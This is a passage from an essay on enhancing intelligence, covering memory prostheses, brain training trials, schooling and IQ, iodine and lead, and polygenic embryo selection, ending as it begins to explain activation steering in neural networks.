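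The model finds that certain patterns tend to come before remembering and others before forgetting, and nobody needs to know why. Nothing in the formula represents what a word means or how the brain stores it. The researchers also found the best place to stimulate by comparing results from electrodes that surgeons had placed for medical reasons. They used some theory, since they knew which brain rhythms tend to accompany good memory, but they relied mostly on prediction and trial, as the search view would predict. They could do this only because the electrodes gave them access to the brain.

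### The hippocampal memory prosthesis

Robert Hampson, Theodore Berger, Dong Song and their colleagues have tried the more ambitious approach of writing a pattern of activity into the hippocampus. Signals there pass from a region called CA3 to another called CA1. The researchers recorded neurons in both regions while patients looked at a picture that they would soon have to pick out from several others. They fitted a model that used the firing in CA3 to predict when the CA1 neurons would fire next. In later trials, a device used the model to calculate the pattern that CA1 should produce and delivered it there as electrical pulses.

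In 2018 Hampson and colleagues reported that short-term memory for the pictures improved by 37% in eight patients, and memory after a delay by 35%. These are the largest gains from any form of brain stimulation discussed here. The researchers call the pattern the patient's own memory code, but they didn't have to decipher it, because the model learns only which output usually follows which input. Someone could similarly learn to complete phrases in a foreign language without knowing what they mean.

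A later version came closer to testing whether researchers can write specific information into memory. In 2024 Brent Roeder, Hampson and colleagues reported that they had fitted a model to find firing patterns in 14 patients that went with categories of picture, such as animals or buildings. They then stimulated the hippocampus with these patterns while patients looked at pictures. Memory changed noticeably in only about 22% of cases, sometimes for the worse. The figure was nearly 40% among patients with poor memory who were stimulated on both sides of the brain.

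The group that invented the method ran both studies, and independent researchers have not yet confirmed the results in people. Many patients with epilepsy have impaired memory, so the device may be repairing a weak signal, which would do nothing for someone whose hippocampus already produces a good one.

### Brain-computer interfaces

Most brain-computer interfaces read signals from the brain rather than stimulating it, and turn those signals into cursor movements, robotic arm movements or synthetic speech. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reported on a man with motor neurone disease whose speech had become very hard to understand. Using 256 electrodes in his speech cortex, a computer identified 97.5% of the words he tried to say, from a vocabulary of 125,000, and he could converse at about 32 words a minute. By early 2026, Elon Musk's company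 Neuralink had implanted a device with about 1,000 electrodes in roughly 20 people with paralysis, who use it mainly to control computers.

These devices restore abilities their users had lost, and they are still slower than a healthy body. People normally talk at about 150 words a minute, so a healthy person would gain nothing from the speech device. As of late 2026, no published trial seems to have shown that a brain-computer interface improves a healthy person's memory, reasoning or learning.

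Such a trial would be hard to justify, because opening the skull carries risks of bleeding and infection. In 2014, Phil Kennedy, a healthy neurologist, paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes in his brain to study speech, and he temporarily lost the ability to talk. Even if surgery became safe, 1,000 electrodes would reach only a tiny share of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so no one has yet fully tested the access view. But the electrode experiments suggest that researchers with much better access would also need a way to find out which changes help.

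## Brain training and schooling

Practice also changes the brain, without drugs or electrodes. Synapses grow stronger with use, so exercising a mental ability hard enough might improve it. In 2004 Torkel Klingberg's group in Stockholm encouraged this hope by reporting that parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex became more active after five weeks of working memory practice. Companies were soon selling brain-training programs to healthy people. Schooling changes the brain too, but it predates neuroscience by thousands of years. The evidence that schooling raises intelligence test scores is much better than the evidence for brain training.

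### The dual n-back task

In this exercise, the player hears a letter and sees a square in one of eight positions, with a new pair every three seconds. The player presses one key if the letter matches the one n steps earlier, and another key if the position does. With n = 2, a short run could go like this:

| Step | Letter | Square | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | Top left | None |
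| 2 | T | Bottom right | None |
| 3 | K | Top right | Letter (same as step 1) |
| 4 | R | Bottom right | Position (same as step 2) |
| 5 | K | Top right | Both (same as step 3) |

The player must remember the last two letters and positions and replace the oldest ones at every step. The program also adjusts the difficulty. In the version used in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training* (Redick, Shipstead and colleagues, 2013), n rose by one after a round with more than 90% accuracy and fell by one after a round below 70%.

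The aim is to improve fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without earlier knowledge. People with a large working memory tend to have high fluid intelligence. Redick and colleagues cite estimates that the two share about half their variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. *Enhancing Intelligence* gives a common explanation, that both depend on how many items and relationships between them a person can keep in mind at once. Someone solving a puzzle with three rules has to remember two of them while looking for the third. If working memory limits reasoning in this way, enlarging it should improve reasoning.

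However, a correlation between working memory and reasoning doesn't show that working memory limits reasoning, since something else could limit both. Practice might also improve people's scores by teaching them tactics for the task, without enlarging their working memory.

### A striking result and the attempts to repeat it

Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008), in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, reported that dual n-back practice raised fluid intelligence, and that more practice raised it further. Their volunteers trained about 25 minutes a day for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, while control groups did no training between the tests. According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, training explained 7% of the variance in the final reasoning scores. That corresponds to at most about 0.55 standard deviations, or eight points on an IQ-like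 scale, from less than eight hours of practice, which would be a larger gain than any drug has produced in healthy people.

Redick and colleagues found several problems with this result. It combined four experiments, some with as few as seven or eight people in a group. The people who trained for 8 days took a different reasoning test from the others, and those who trained for 19 days had twice as long for their test as those who trained for 12 or 17. Only two of the four experiments found a benefit. In a larger study in 2010, Jaeggi and her colleagues gave everyone two tests made up of the same kind of puzzle, so a real improvement in reasoning should have shown up on both. On one, the dual n-back group improved by 0.98 standard deviations and the control group by 0.10. On the other, the gains were 0.49 and 0.29, which did not differ significantly.

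Redick and his colleagues then ran their own trial on 73 young adults. Fifty-three completed 20 training sessions on either the dual n-back task or a visual search task, in which they had to find an F among Es and Ts. The other 20 did no training. Everyone took 17 tests of reasoning, multitasking, working memory, knowledge and speed before, during and after the training period. Both trained groups got better at their own task, but neither gained more than the untrained group on any of the abilities tested. A trial of this size could have missed a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, but probably not one as large as the better result from 2010.

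Other researchers had similar results. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* reports that people who did 20 sessions were still better at the dual n-back task six months later, but had not improved even on other tests of working memory. Lawlor-Savage and Goghari (2016), in *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults*, found no benefit over a processing-speed exercise in 57 people aged 30 to 60. Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues, in *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence*, had people practise remembering items while doing another task. They improved on similar tasks with different materials (near transfer), but not on tests of fluid intelligence, which were unlike the tasks they had practised (far transfer).

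*Putting brain training to the test* (Owen, Hampshire et al., 2010) reports the largest trial, a six-week online study that 11,430 viewers of a BBC television programme completed. One group practised reasoning and planning, another practised a mixture of memory, attention and arithmetic, and a control group looked up answers to obscure questions. The trained groups improved on the tasks they practised but hardly at all on others. On a test of remembering digits, the group that did memory exercises gained about 0.03 of a digit, while the control group gained 0.2. The researchers asked for only ten minutes of practice three times a week and couldn't supervise it, so the trial is a better test of casual brain training than of an intensive course. But people who did more sessions didn't benefit noticeably more.

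### Why the control group matters

A control group that does nothing between the tests is enough to show how much people improve just by taking them again. But people who have spent weeks on a program may also expect to do better and try harder. If t is the true effect of training and e is the effect of expectation and effort, then

gain over an untrained group = t + e

gain over an active control group = t

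The second line holds only if the control group's activity raises expectations as much as the training does. Redick and his colleagues chose visual search for this reason. It is demanding and gets harder as people practice, but skill at it doesn't depend on working memory.

Expectation can have a large effect on test scores. In 2016 Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues recruited 50 students, half with a flyer that advertised brain training and half with one that offered only course credit. All the students did the same hour of dual n-back practice. Those who answered the brain-training flyer then scored five to ten IQ points higher than before, and the others did not improve. One hour is very unlikely to have made anyone that much more intelligent. However, the students chose which flyer to answer, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

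Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme pooled 145 comparisons from 87 publications in 2016. They found that working memory training improved performance on other working memory tests, but they found no convincing evidence that it improved reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic compared with active control groups. In 2017, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet found that better-designed studies of chess, music and working memory training reported smaller benefits. In 2019, they and their colleagues combined many earlier meta-analyses and estimated that far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike those trained, was about zero after allowing for placebo effects and publication bias. Caviola and Faber were more favourable in 2015. They reported medium to large effects for computer training and games, but noted that these might be due to similarities between the training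 and the tests.

In Redick's trial, neither the brain-training group nor the active control group outperformed the untrained group. If the control task had also made people smarter, so that subtracting its effect hid a real benefit of brain training, both groups should have outperformed the untrained one.

### Twenty years of the ACTIVE trial

The best evidence for brain training comes from older people. In 1998 and 1999, researchers recruited 2,802 Americans aged 65 and over for the ACTIVE trial and randomly assigned them to memory, reasoning or speed training, or to no training. The trained groups had up to ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five or six weeks. In the speed task, described in NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026), people identified an object in the centre of a screen while locating another towards the edge, and the program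 showed both for less time as they improved.

Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, report that 87% of the speed group, 74% of the reasoning group and 26% of the memory group reliably improved on the ability they had practised. The benefits of speed and reasoning training were near transfer, but they were still measurable ten years later. Defenders also point to everyday benefits. *Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels* cites a study in which speed training cut at-fault car crashes by 48%. Safe driving depends partly on noticing things at the edge of view, so the training may have helped without making anyone more intelligent.

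Coe and her colleagues used insurance records to find out which of 2,021 participants later received a diagnosis of dementia. Some people had also received booster sessions about one and three years after the original training. The results are hazard ratios, so 0.75 means that the rate of new diagnoses was 25% lower:

| Comparison | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to speed training, compared with no training | 0.87 | 0.72 to 1.05 |
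| Speed training with boosters, compared with no training | 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.95 |
| Speed training without boosters, compared with no training | 1.01 | 0.81 to 1.27 |
| Speed training with boosters, compared with speed training without them | 0.81 | 0.66 to 1.00 |

Memory and reasoning training had no significant effect, with or without boosters. NIH, which funded the research, emphasised the 25% reduction, but only people who had finished at least eight of the ten original sessions could receive boosters, and they may have been healthier to begin with. Across the three kinds of training, 43% of those who finished that many sessions were later diagnosed with dementia, compared with 52% of those who did not. A fairer comparison includes only people who finished that many sessions, and compares those randomly given boosters with those who were not. That gives a reduction of 19%, with a confidence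 interval that only just reaches zero.

The 25% result also has a p-value of about 0.02, which would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing six groups (three kinds of training, each with and without boosters). Boosters had been part of the trial from the start, but Coe and colleagues left them out of their preregistered plan, which they say was a mistake. One of the researchers owns stock in the company that sells the speed training. However, expectation is unlikely to affect a doctor's diagnosis many years later.

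If speed training does delay dementia, that would matter far more to most people than a few points on a test. But it would protect them from a later disease rather than raise their intelligence above its normal level. Nobody knows how it would work, though the researchers suggest the effect could arise because the speed task adapted to each person's ability, or because it trained automatic skills rather than deliberate strategies.

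### Measuring what a year of school does

People with more education have higher IQs, but that is partly because people with higher IQs stay in education longer. Researchers can't randomly keep children out of school to separate the two effects, so they look for situations that come close. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled studies of three kinds, with 615,812 participants in total:

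| Method | Who is compared | Participants | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier test scores | Adults with more or less education, after allowing for a test they took when younger | 51,645 | 1.2 |
| Changes in the law | People who had to stay at school longer and people who did not | 456,963 | 2.1 |
| Birthday cut-offs | Children on either side of the age limit for starting school | 107,204 | 5.2 |

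Norway provides a good example of a change in the law. Between 1955 and 1972, its government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, but some areas made the change before others. Researchers could therefore compare men from different areas who took the same test on entering military service at about 19. They calculated

effect of one year = difference in average IQ ÷ difference in average years of schooling

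Suppose the reform raised average IQ by 0.74 points and average schooling by only 0.2 years, because most pupils would have stayed on anyway. The effect of one year would then be 0.74 ÷ 0.2 = 3.7 points, which is the actual estimate for Norway. The men's expectations can't easily explain this effect, because they weren't taking part in an experiment on intelligence. But the estimate applies only to men whom the law kept in school, and a year at university may do less for a strong student.

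The birthday method compares children who are almost the same age but in different school years. If pupils must turn six by 1 September, a child born on 31 August starts a year before one born on 2 September. Researchers estimate how much test scores rise with age within each year group, and count any extra jump at the cut-off as the effect of school. In an Israeli study of more than 12,000 children, a year of school raised scores about twice as much as a year of age did. But the children in studies using this method were about ten years old on average, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that checked whether the gains lasted into adulthood.

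Studies that adjust for earlier scores have a different weakness, measurement error in those scores, which *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* examines. Suppose future university students are already ten points ahead at age 12, and 20% of the variation in scores within each group is measurement error. Adjusting for those scores would then remove only eight of the ten points. The other two would look like an effect of university, equal to 0.67 points a year over a three-year degree. That is more than half of the 1.2 points a year that these studies report.

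The changes in the law therefore give the most trustworthy estimate, about two IQ points per year of school, or 1.4 after Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's correction for publication bias. The effect was no smaller in people tested in old age than in those tested at 18. Multiplying the estimate by 12 years of school would be wrong, though, because nobody has established whether later years add as much as earlier ones.

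A year of school includes roughly 900 hours of lessons, so a gain of two IQ points per year works out to about 450 hours per point. At that rate, the ten or so hours of practice in Redick's trial would raise IQ by about 0.02 points, which is too small to detect. The trials show that a few hours of memory exercises don't have the large effect that Jaeggi and her colleagues reported, but they didn't test whether years of varied mental work would raise IQ.

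### General ability or specific skills

A higher IQ score could mean that pupils have become better at thinking in general, or only at the kinds of thinking that schools teach. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell which, because most of the studies reported scores on separate tests rather than a measure of what the tests had in common. In the birthday studies, a year of school added 6.2 points on tests of material that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic, and 3.8 points on other tests. The second gain, though smaller, means that schools do more than teach pupils the answers.

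*Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (2015), by Stuart Ritchie and two colleagues, is the most direct attempt to find out whether schooling raises general ability or only particular skills. They used data on 1,091 people in Scotland who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and ten different tests at about 70. If schooling had raised general ability, people with more of it should have done better across all ten tests, and most of all on those that best reflect general ability. The data fitted better with schooling having separate effects on particular skills. The question is still open, because this is one study of people who went to school in the 1940s and 1950s, and its result depends on adjusting for their scores at 11.

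Specific skills can still help with a wide range of tasks. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that knowledge can improve memory and reasoning by giving people better strategies. For example, a pupil who has learned to sort things into categories can remember a shopping list by grouping the vegetables together. This strategy helps with many more tasks than dual n-back practice does, though it doesn't enlarge working memory.

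### The Flynn effect and its reversal

The rise in IQ scores over the past century, which Walsh used as evidence that intelligence increases only slowly, raises the same question on a larger scale. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek pooled results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found that scores had risen by about 2.8 points a decade since 1909. Scores rose by about four points a decade on tests of fluid intelligence and about two on tests of knowledge. *Pervasiveness of the IQ Rise* reports a gain of 2.3 points a decade on a German vocabulary test between 1971 and 2007.

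A rise of 2.8 points a decade adds up to 28 points over a century. If these gains were entirely in general ability, the average person of a hundred years ago would have an IQ of about 72 by today's standards, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. That is hard to believe, because people at the time ran farms and railways. James Flynn, after whom the effect is named, thought people had become used to classifying things and reasoning about hypothetical cases. Someone in 1900 who was asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common might have answered that people use dogs to hunt rabbits. A modern child answers that both are mammals, which earns more points.

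Longer schooling probably explains part of the rise. If average schooling increases by five years and each year adds two points, scores go up by ten. Smaller families, more demanding jobs and greater familiarity with tests may have contributed too.

In some countries, including Norway, Denmark and Finland, scores have since begun to fall. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg showed in 2018 that Norwegian conscripts' scores rose across birth years until about 1975 and then declined. They found the same rise and fall when they compared brothers, so neither immigration nor changes in which families have more children can be the main reason. Something in the environment must have changed, perhaps schooling, reading habits or how well the old tests suit young people, but nobody has shown what.

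### Nutrition, iodine and lead

Better nutrition may also have raised scores, since people grew taller over the same period. But in some countries scores kept rising after heights had levelled off, so nutrition can't be the whole explanation.

The evidence is clearer for iodine. The body uses it to make thyroid hormones, which a fetus needs for its brain to develop, and a severe shortage in pregnancy can cause lasting intellectual disability. A shortage later in childhood can also impair cognition. In a trial published in 2006, Michael Zimmermann and colleagues gave iodine or a placebo to 310 iodine-deficient schoolchildren in Albania. After 24 weeks, the children who received iodine did better on four of seven tests, including one of reasoning.

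American companies began adding iodine to salt in 1924. James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil estimated in 2017 that this raised IQ by about 15 points in the quarter of the population with the least iodine, and raised the national average by about 3.5 points. They had no IQ scores, so they inferred the gain from whether the army had assigned recruits to a branch that required high test scores. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but a 3.5-point rise would equal more than a decade of the Flynn effect.

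Lead harms developing brains, and for much of the twentieth century children breathed it in from car exhaust. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points, and of those born in the late 1960s by about six. Removing lead from petrol probably helped later generations, but it can't explain the earlier rise in scores, because exposure was increasing then.

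Iodised salt and unleaded petrol can raise a country's average intelligence, but they prevent damage rather than enhance anyone. Once nobody lacks iodine or breathes in lead, neither can raise the average further.

### Raising scores without a theory of the brain

People achieved most of these gains without knowing how the brain produces intelligence, and some without trying to make anyone more intelligent. American companies added iodine to salt to prevent goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that cleaned car exhaust. Schools developed over centuries as teachers tried different methods and copied one another. These examples fit the view that trial and selection matter more than understanding, although researchers had to learn that iodine prevents goitre and that lead is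 poisonous.

Brain training had more theory behind it than schooling and achieved less, but this is not strong evidence against the value of theory. The reasoning behind the dual n-back task came mainly from correlations between test scores. It explained little about what limits working memory in the brain or how practice might change that limit. The task's failure shows that correlations don't reliably predict the effects of an intervention, which is a problem in any science.

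Schooling also shows that people can improve a brain without direct access to its circuits. A teacher sets exercises and corrects mistakes, and the pupil's brain adjusts its own synapses, much as training adjusts a neural network's weights.

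## Whether genes show room for higher intelligence

If some people inherit higher intelligence without drawbacks, then others could in principle share improvements that evolution hasn't spread to everyone. Twin studies suggest that genes account for about half or more of the differences in adult IQ within rich countries. But they don't show how much higher intelligence could go, or what drawbacks that would have. Studies of DNA give a partial answer, and parents can also use their results to choose embryos for intelligence.

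### Adding up thousands of variants

People's DNA differs at millions of places, and the versions found at each place are called variants. To find variants associated with higher test scores, geneticists run a genome-wide association study. They collect DNA and test scores from hundreds of thousands of people and estimate, separately for each variant, how much the average score changes with each copy. Thousands of variants contribute, and a typical one changes the average score by a small fraction of an IQ point.

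A polygenic score adds these effects up for one person. *Associations of genetic variants for educational success with risk and time preferences* gives the usual formula, a weighted sum:

score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃ + …

where g is the number of copies of a variant that the person carries (0, 1 or 2) and w is its estimated effect. Suppose three variants have effects of 0.03, −0.02 and 0.01 IQ points. Someone with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third scores 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04. Nobody has to know what any of the variants does. One of them might even do nothing itself but lie close to a variant that matters, because people inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together.

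With so many small effects, there could be a lot of room above the most intelligent people alive. Suppose intelligence depends equally on 10,000 places in the genome, each with a better and a worse version that are equally common. Everyone has two copies of each place, so a person could carry up to 20,000 better versions. The average would be 10,000, with a standard deviation of √(20,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 71. A one-in-a-billion person, six standard deviations above average, would still carry only about 10,420. The effects would probably stop adding up at some unknown point long before 20,000.

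Breeders have found room for large genetic gains in animals. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues reported raising old and new strains of chicken on the same feed. At eight weeks, birds from a 1957 strain weighed 0.9 kilograms and birds from a 2005 strain weighed 4.2. Intelligence might not respond as well as weight, and the extra growth harmed the chickens' health.

### Prediction among strangers and among siblings

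Genetic scores from 2018 studies with around 300,000 participants explained about 5% of the variance in intelligence among unrelated people. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* (Lin and Plomin, 2025) reports 12% among British young adults, though its score predicted very little in infancy. Researchers at Herasight, a company that screens embryos, report 16% on a short reasoning test in UK Biobank, a large medical database.

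Parents who choose an embryo are choosing between siblings, whose differences are harder to predict from genes than those between strangers. Siblings differ less genetically. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* also explains that genetic scores work partly by predicting a person's ancestry and upbringing. Highly educated parents pass on their variants and also fill the house with books, so a variant may be associated with high test scores partly because of the books. Siblings grow up in the same house and inherit their parents' variants at random, so comparing them removes most of this effect.

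In 4,642 pairs of siblings, the effect of Herasight's score fell from 0.41 standard deviations to 0.36, or about 12%. If that is right, family background explains only a small part of the score's effect. Herasight keeps its formula secret, so outsiders can't verify how well the score predicts. However, the effect of a score that its researchers built from public data fell by a similar amount. Both results apply to people of European descent, who make up most of the volunteers in genetic studies. The effect of Herasight's score was only about two-thirds as large among African American children as among white American children.

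### What parents gain by choosing an embryo

Doctors performing in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually end up with several embryos. A laboratory can read the DNA of each, and parents can implant the one with the highest score. Their expected gain over an average embryo is

expected gain = E(n) × 15 × √(r² ÷ 2)

where E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and r² is the share of variance that the score explains in the population. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The formula divides r² by two because siblings have half the genetic variance of the population.

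For ten embryos, E(n) is 1.54, so a score that explains 5% gives 1.54 × 15 × 0.158, or about 3.6 IQ points. Five embryos, a more typical number, give 2.8 points. A hundred embryos instead of ten would raise the gain by only about 60%.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, checked this kind of calculation by combining the DNA of real adults into simulated embryos. Their score explained 4.3% of the variance, and they found gains of about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had estimated a gain of 11.5 points with ten embryos in 2014. They were asking what a much better score could do, and their figure comes out of the same formula if the score explains 50% of the variance:

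| Share of variance explained | Basis for the figure | Gain with 5 embryos | Gain with 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Scores from around 2018 | 2.8 points | 3.6 points |
| 14% | A 2022 estimate of the most that common variants could explain among siblings | 4.6 points | 6.1 points |
| 19% | The claim of Nucleus Genomics, a screening company, in 2026 | 5.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 50% | Matches Shulman and Bostrom's estimate | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

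These gains assume that the chosen embryo becomes a child, but many embryos don't. If each embryo has a 50% chance of leading to a birth and parents try them in order of score, the expected gain from ten embryos and a 5% score falls from 3.6 points to about 2.7. If the score is also 12% weaker among siblings, the gain falls to 2.3. Parents who also select for other traits gain less. By Karavani and colleagues' formula, selecting equally for four unrelated traits halves the gain in each.

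The result for one child is also very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues consider parents of average IQ who choose the highest-scoring of ten embryos, using a genetic score that explains 15% of the variation in IQ. The child's expected IQ is 106, but the 95% range runs from 88 to 125, and the chance of an IQ below 100 is about one in four. They also tested scores for height, which are more accurate, in 28 large families with grown-up children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven of the families.

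### What companies claim

Several American companies now sell embryo scores for traits including IQ, as Stein (2026) reports in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*. One of them, Heliospect Genomics, has advertised a gain of more than six IQ points, according to Truthout's *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics*. In September 2026, the founder of Nucleus said its new model could optimise embryos for 14 IQ points.

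Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that that number is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. A blog post, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, had already objected to such comparisons because no parent would deliberately pick the worst embryo. According to the company's own white paper, the gain over an average embryo is about 7 points.

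The 7 points follow from the formula if the score explains 19% of the variance in cognitive ability, but that 19% is open to question. Nucleus measured how well its score predicts results on UK Biobank's 13-question reasoning test, then adjusted the result upwards to allow for the test's unreliability. When people take the test twice, their scores correlate at only about 0.61. If Nucleus used a similar figure for reliability, its score explains about 12% of the variance before the adjustment, and the gain would be 5.5 points. Some adjustment is reasonable, because a noisy test makes any predictor look worse than it is. But Nucleus's adjustment assumes that everything the test measures reliably is general ability, when some of it may be skill with words and numbers.

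The American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately tell which embryo will be the smartest, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog's objection would hold even if the 7 points were right, because choosing embryos by score can produce a small average gain and still usually miss the best one. When Karavani and colleagues compared seven children at a time in the families they studied, the child with the highest score for height was the tallest about 32% of the time. That score explained 24% of the variance in height, so a score that explains 19% would probably identify the smartest child less often.

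Independent researchers are divided, as Porneso (2026) notes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*. The geneticist writing in Truthout says family environment almost certainly grossly inflates the scores' predictive power. The sibling data suggest less inflation for IQ, but they come from a company with a product to sell. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called this kind of screening unproven and said clinics should not use it yet. Nobody can check the companies' predictions directly, because the first child born after screening with polygenic scores is only about six.

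### Harmful mutations or trade-offs

Geneticists have at least two possible explanations for why not everybody already has the higher-scoring variants. The first is that much of the variation in intelligence comes from mildly harmful mutations. Every child is born with roughly 70 new mutations, most of them harmless, and selection removes the slightly harmful ones slowly. A mutation that reduces the number of surviving children by 0.1% takes about 700 generations, or 17,000 years, to become half as common, and new mutations keep arriving in the meantime. If this explanation is right, more intelligent people simply have fewer harmful mutations, and replacing everyone's harmful variants with the normal ones would raise intelligence with few drawbacks.

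This reading predicts that many of the important variants are rare and that most of them lower intelligence. Karavani and colleagues cite a 2018 family study that attributed more than half of the inherited variation in cognitive ability to variants too rare for standard methods to detect. In 2023 Chia-Yen Chen and colleagues identified eight genes in which rare damaging variants are associated with lower cognitive performance. This evidence is limited, because badly damaged genes could account for only a small share of the differences between people. Most polygenic scores rely on common variants, so choosing an embryo by its score would leave much of the load in place.

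On the second reading, the variation reflects trade-offs like the one proposed for the COMT gene. Each version of a common variant has some advantage, so raising intelligence by changing common variants would make something else worse.

Common variants don't have to involve a trade-off, though. Over most of prehistory, the human population behaved genetically like one of about 10,000 people. In a population that small, if a variant changes the number of surviving children by less than about one part in 20,000, its spread depends more on chance than on selection. A variant that adds a hundredth of an IQ point could easily fall below that threshold. Thousands of variants that raise intelligence with no downside may therefore never have spread to everyone.

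### Whether higher scores carry costs

If trade-offs were common, variants that raise intelligence should often raise the risk of something bad. The best-supported example is autism. *Science fictions* reports a genetic correlation of 0.21 between IQ and autism, which means that variants linked to one have a weak tendency to be linked to the other. *Disorder-Specific Genetic Effects Drive the Associations Between Psychopathology and Cognitive Functioning* found the same link within families. Between siblings at age 16, a polygenic score for autism one standard deviation higher went with cognitive test scores 0.096 standard deviations higher, or about 1.4 IQ points. Autism was the only condition whose within-family link remained statistically significant after correction for the number of statistical tests.

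Other possible downsides are smaller or less certain. Variants for higher IQ are also associated with a slightly higher risk of anorexia, and with lower conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. But Karavani and colleagues note that the same variants are associated with lower risks of most psychiatric disorders, as the mutation-load reading would predict. Herasight tested its score against 20 psychological traits in more than 5,000 American children. Those with higher scores had fewer symptoms of ADHD and psychosis, and no more signs of autism. But the children were unrelated, so the higher scorers may have come from better-off families.

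The added risk of a disorder depends on which trait parents select for. *Science fictions* estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos for years of education, instead of IQ, could make bipolar disorder about 1.4 times as likely, raising a 1% risk to 1.4%. This is because years of education and bipolar disorder have a genetic correlation of 0.28. The same method gives a smaller increase in autism risk from selecting for IQ. If common variants explain about 12% of the differences in autism risk, a gain of 3.6 IQ points would raise a 2% chance of autism to about 2.2%.

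Many parents might accept that, but researchers can calculate only the drawbacks they have thought to measure, and larger changes may bring new ones. Karavani and colleagues note that selection for production and growth caused serious health problems in dairy cattle and meat chickens. The genetic evidence so far suggests that modestly higher intelligence has only small drawbacks, but it is weak evidence about intelligence far above today's range.

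### Selection without understanding

Many people object to embryo selection on moral grounds. It recalls the eugenics movement, which led to forced sterilisation, and it may widen inequality if only rich parents can afford it. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, adds that it pressures parents to make their children compete from the start. People also dispute what the scores measure. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* argues that many of the supposedly genetic effects reflect where people live and how well off they are. Comparing siblings removes much of this problem, but not all of it. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a country that refuses to send red-haired children to school. Gene variants for red hair would predict low test scores there, even between siblings, without affecting the brain.

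Parents can select embryos without knowing what each genetic variant does, because selection needs only a correlation between variants and intelligence. A variant that merely lies near one that affects intelligence is still useful for selection, because an embryo with the first will usually have the second as well. Editing the first variant alone would achieve nothing, so gene editing would require knowing which variants have the effect. Knowing more about what variants do can still make selection more accurate. Herasight's method, for example, takes into account which stretches of DNA are active in particular types of cell and which genes are active while the brain develops.

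But selection in humans is slow. At 3.6 points a generation, a family would need about four generations, or a century, to gain 15 points. Average IQ scores rose by nearly twice that over the past century without any selection, and two extra years at school may raise IQ as much as choosing the best of ten embryos. In their abstract, in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), Shulman and Bostrom expect significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They thought much larger changes might be possible if scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from stem cells. A laboratory could then produce far more embryos to choose from, or go through several generations without waiting for children to grow up, but nobody can yet do this safely in humans.

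The evidence therefore suggests that human intelligence is not near its maximum, but that simple changes achieve little. The room for improvement seems to come from thousands of tiny differences across the genome, which a drug that acts on one receptor can't reproduce.

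## Whether knowing a neural network's internals helps to improve it

Even a scientist who knew exactly which genetic differences raise intelligence couldn't introduce them into an adult's brain. Brains are hard to alter as well as hard to understand, so we can't tell from the limited progress in human enhancement which obstacle matters more. Developers can make the equivalent change to an artificial network in seconds, so the main obstacle left is that they understand only a little of what its weights compute.

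If access is the main obstacle, then partial knowledge of networks' internals should therefore already be improving them, but if complexity is the main obstacle, it should be helping little. The evolutionary view predicts that this knowledge will help mainly on tasks that networks haven't been thoroughly trained on, and the search view predicts that further training will help more than this knowledge does.

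A clear success in using interpretability to improve neural networks would be stronger evidence than a failure. The field is young and has far fewer researchers than neuroscience, so a failure may only mean that its methods are still poor.

### Adding a vector to a network's activity

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its layers represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. Call this list h. Activation steering changes what the model does by adding another list, v, while the model is running:

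h' = h + av

The number a sets the strength of the change. The weights stay as they were, so setting a to zero restores the original model. Researchers often find v as follows:

1. They collect texts that show the behaviour they want and texts that don't.
2. They run the model on both sets and record h at one layer.
3. They average h over each set and subtract one average from the other.

If the averages are (2, 5, 1) and (2, 1, 1), v is (0, 4, 0). With a = 0.5, an h of (3, 1, 2) becomes (3, 3, 2).

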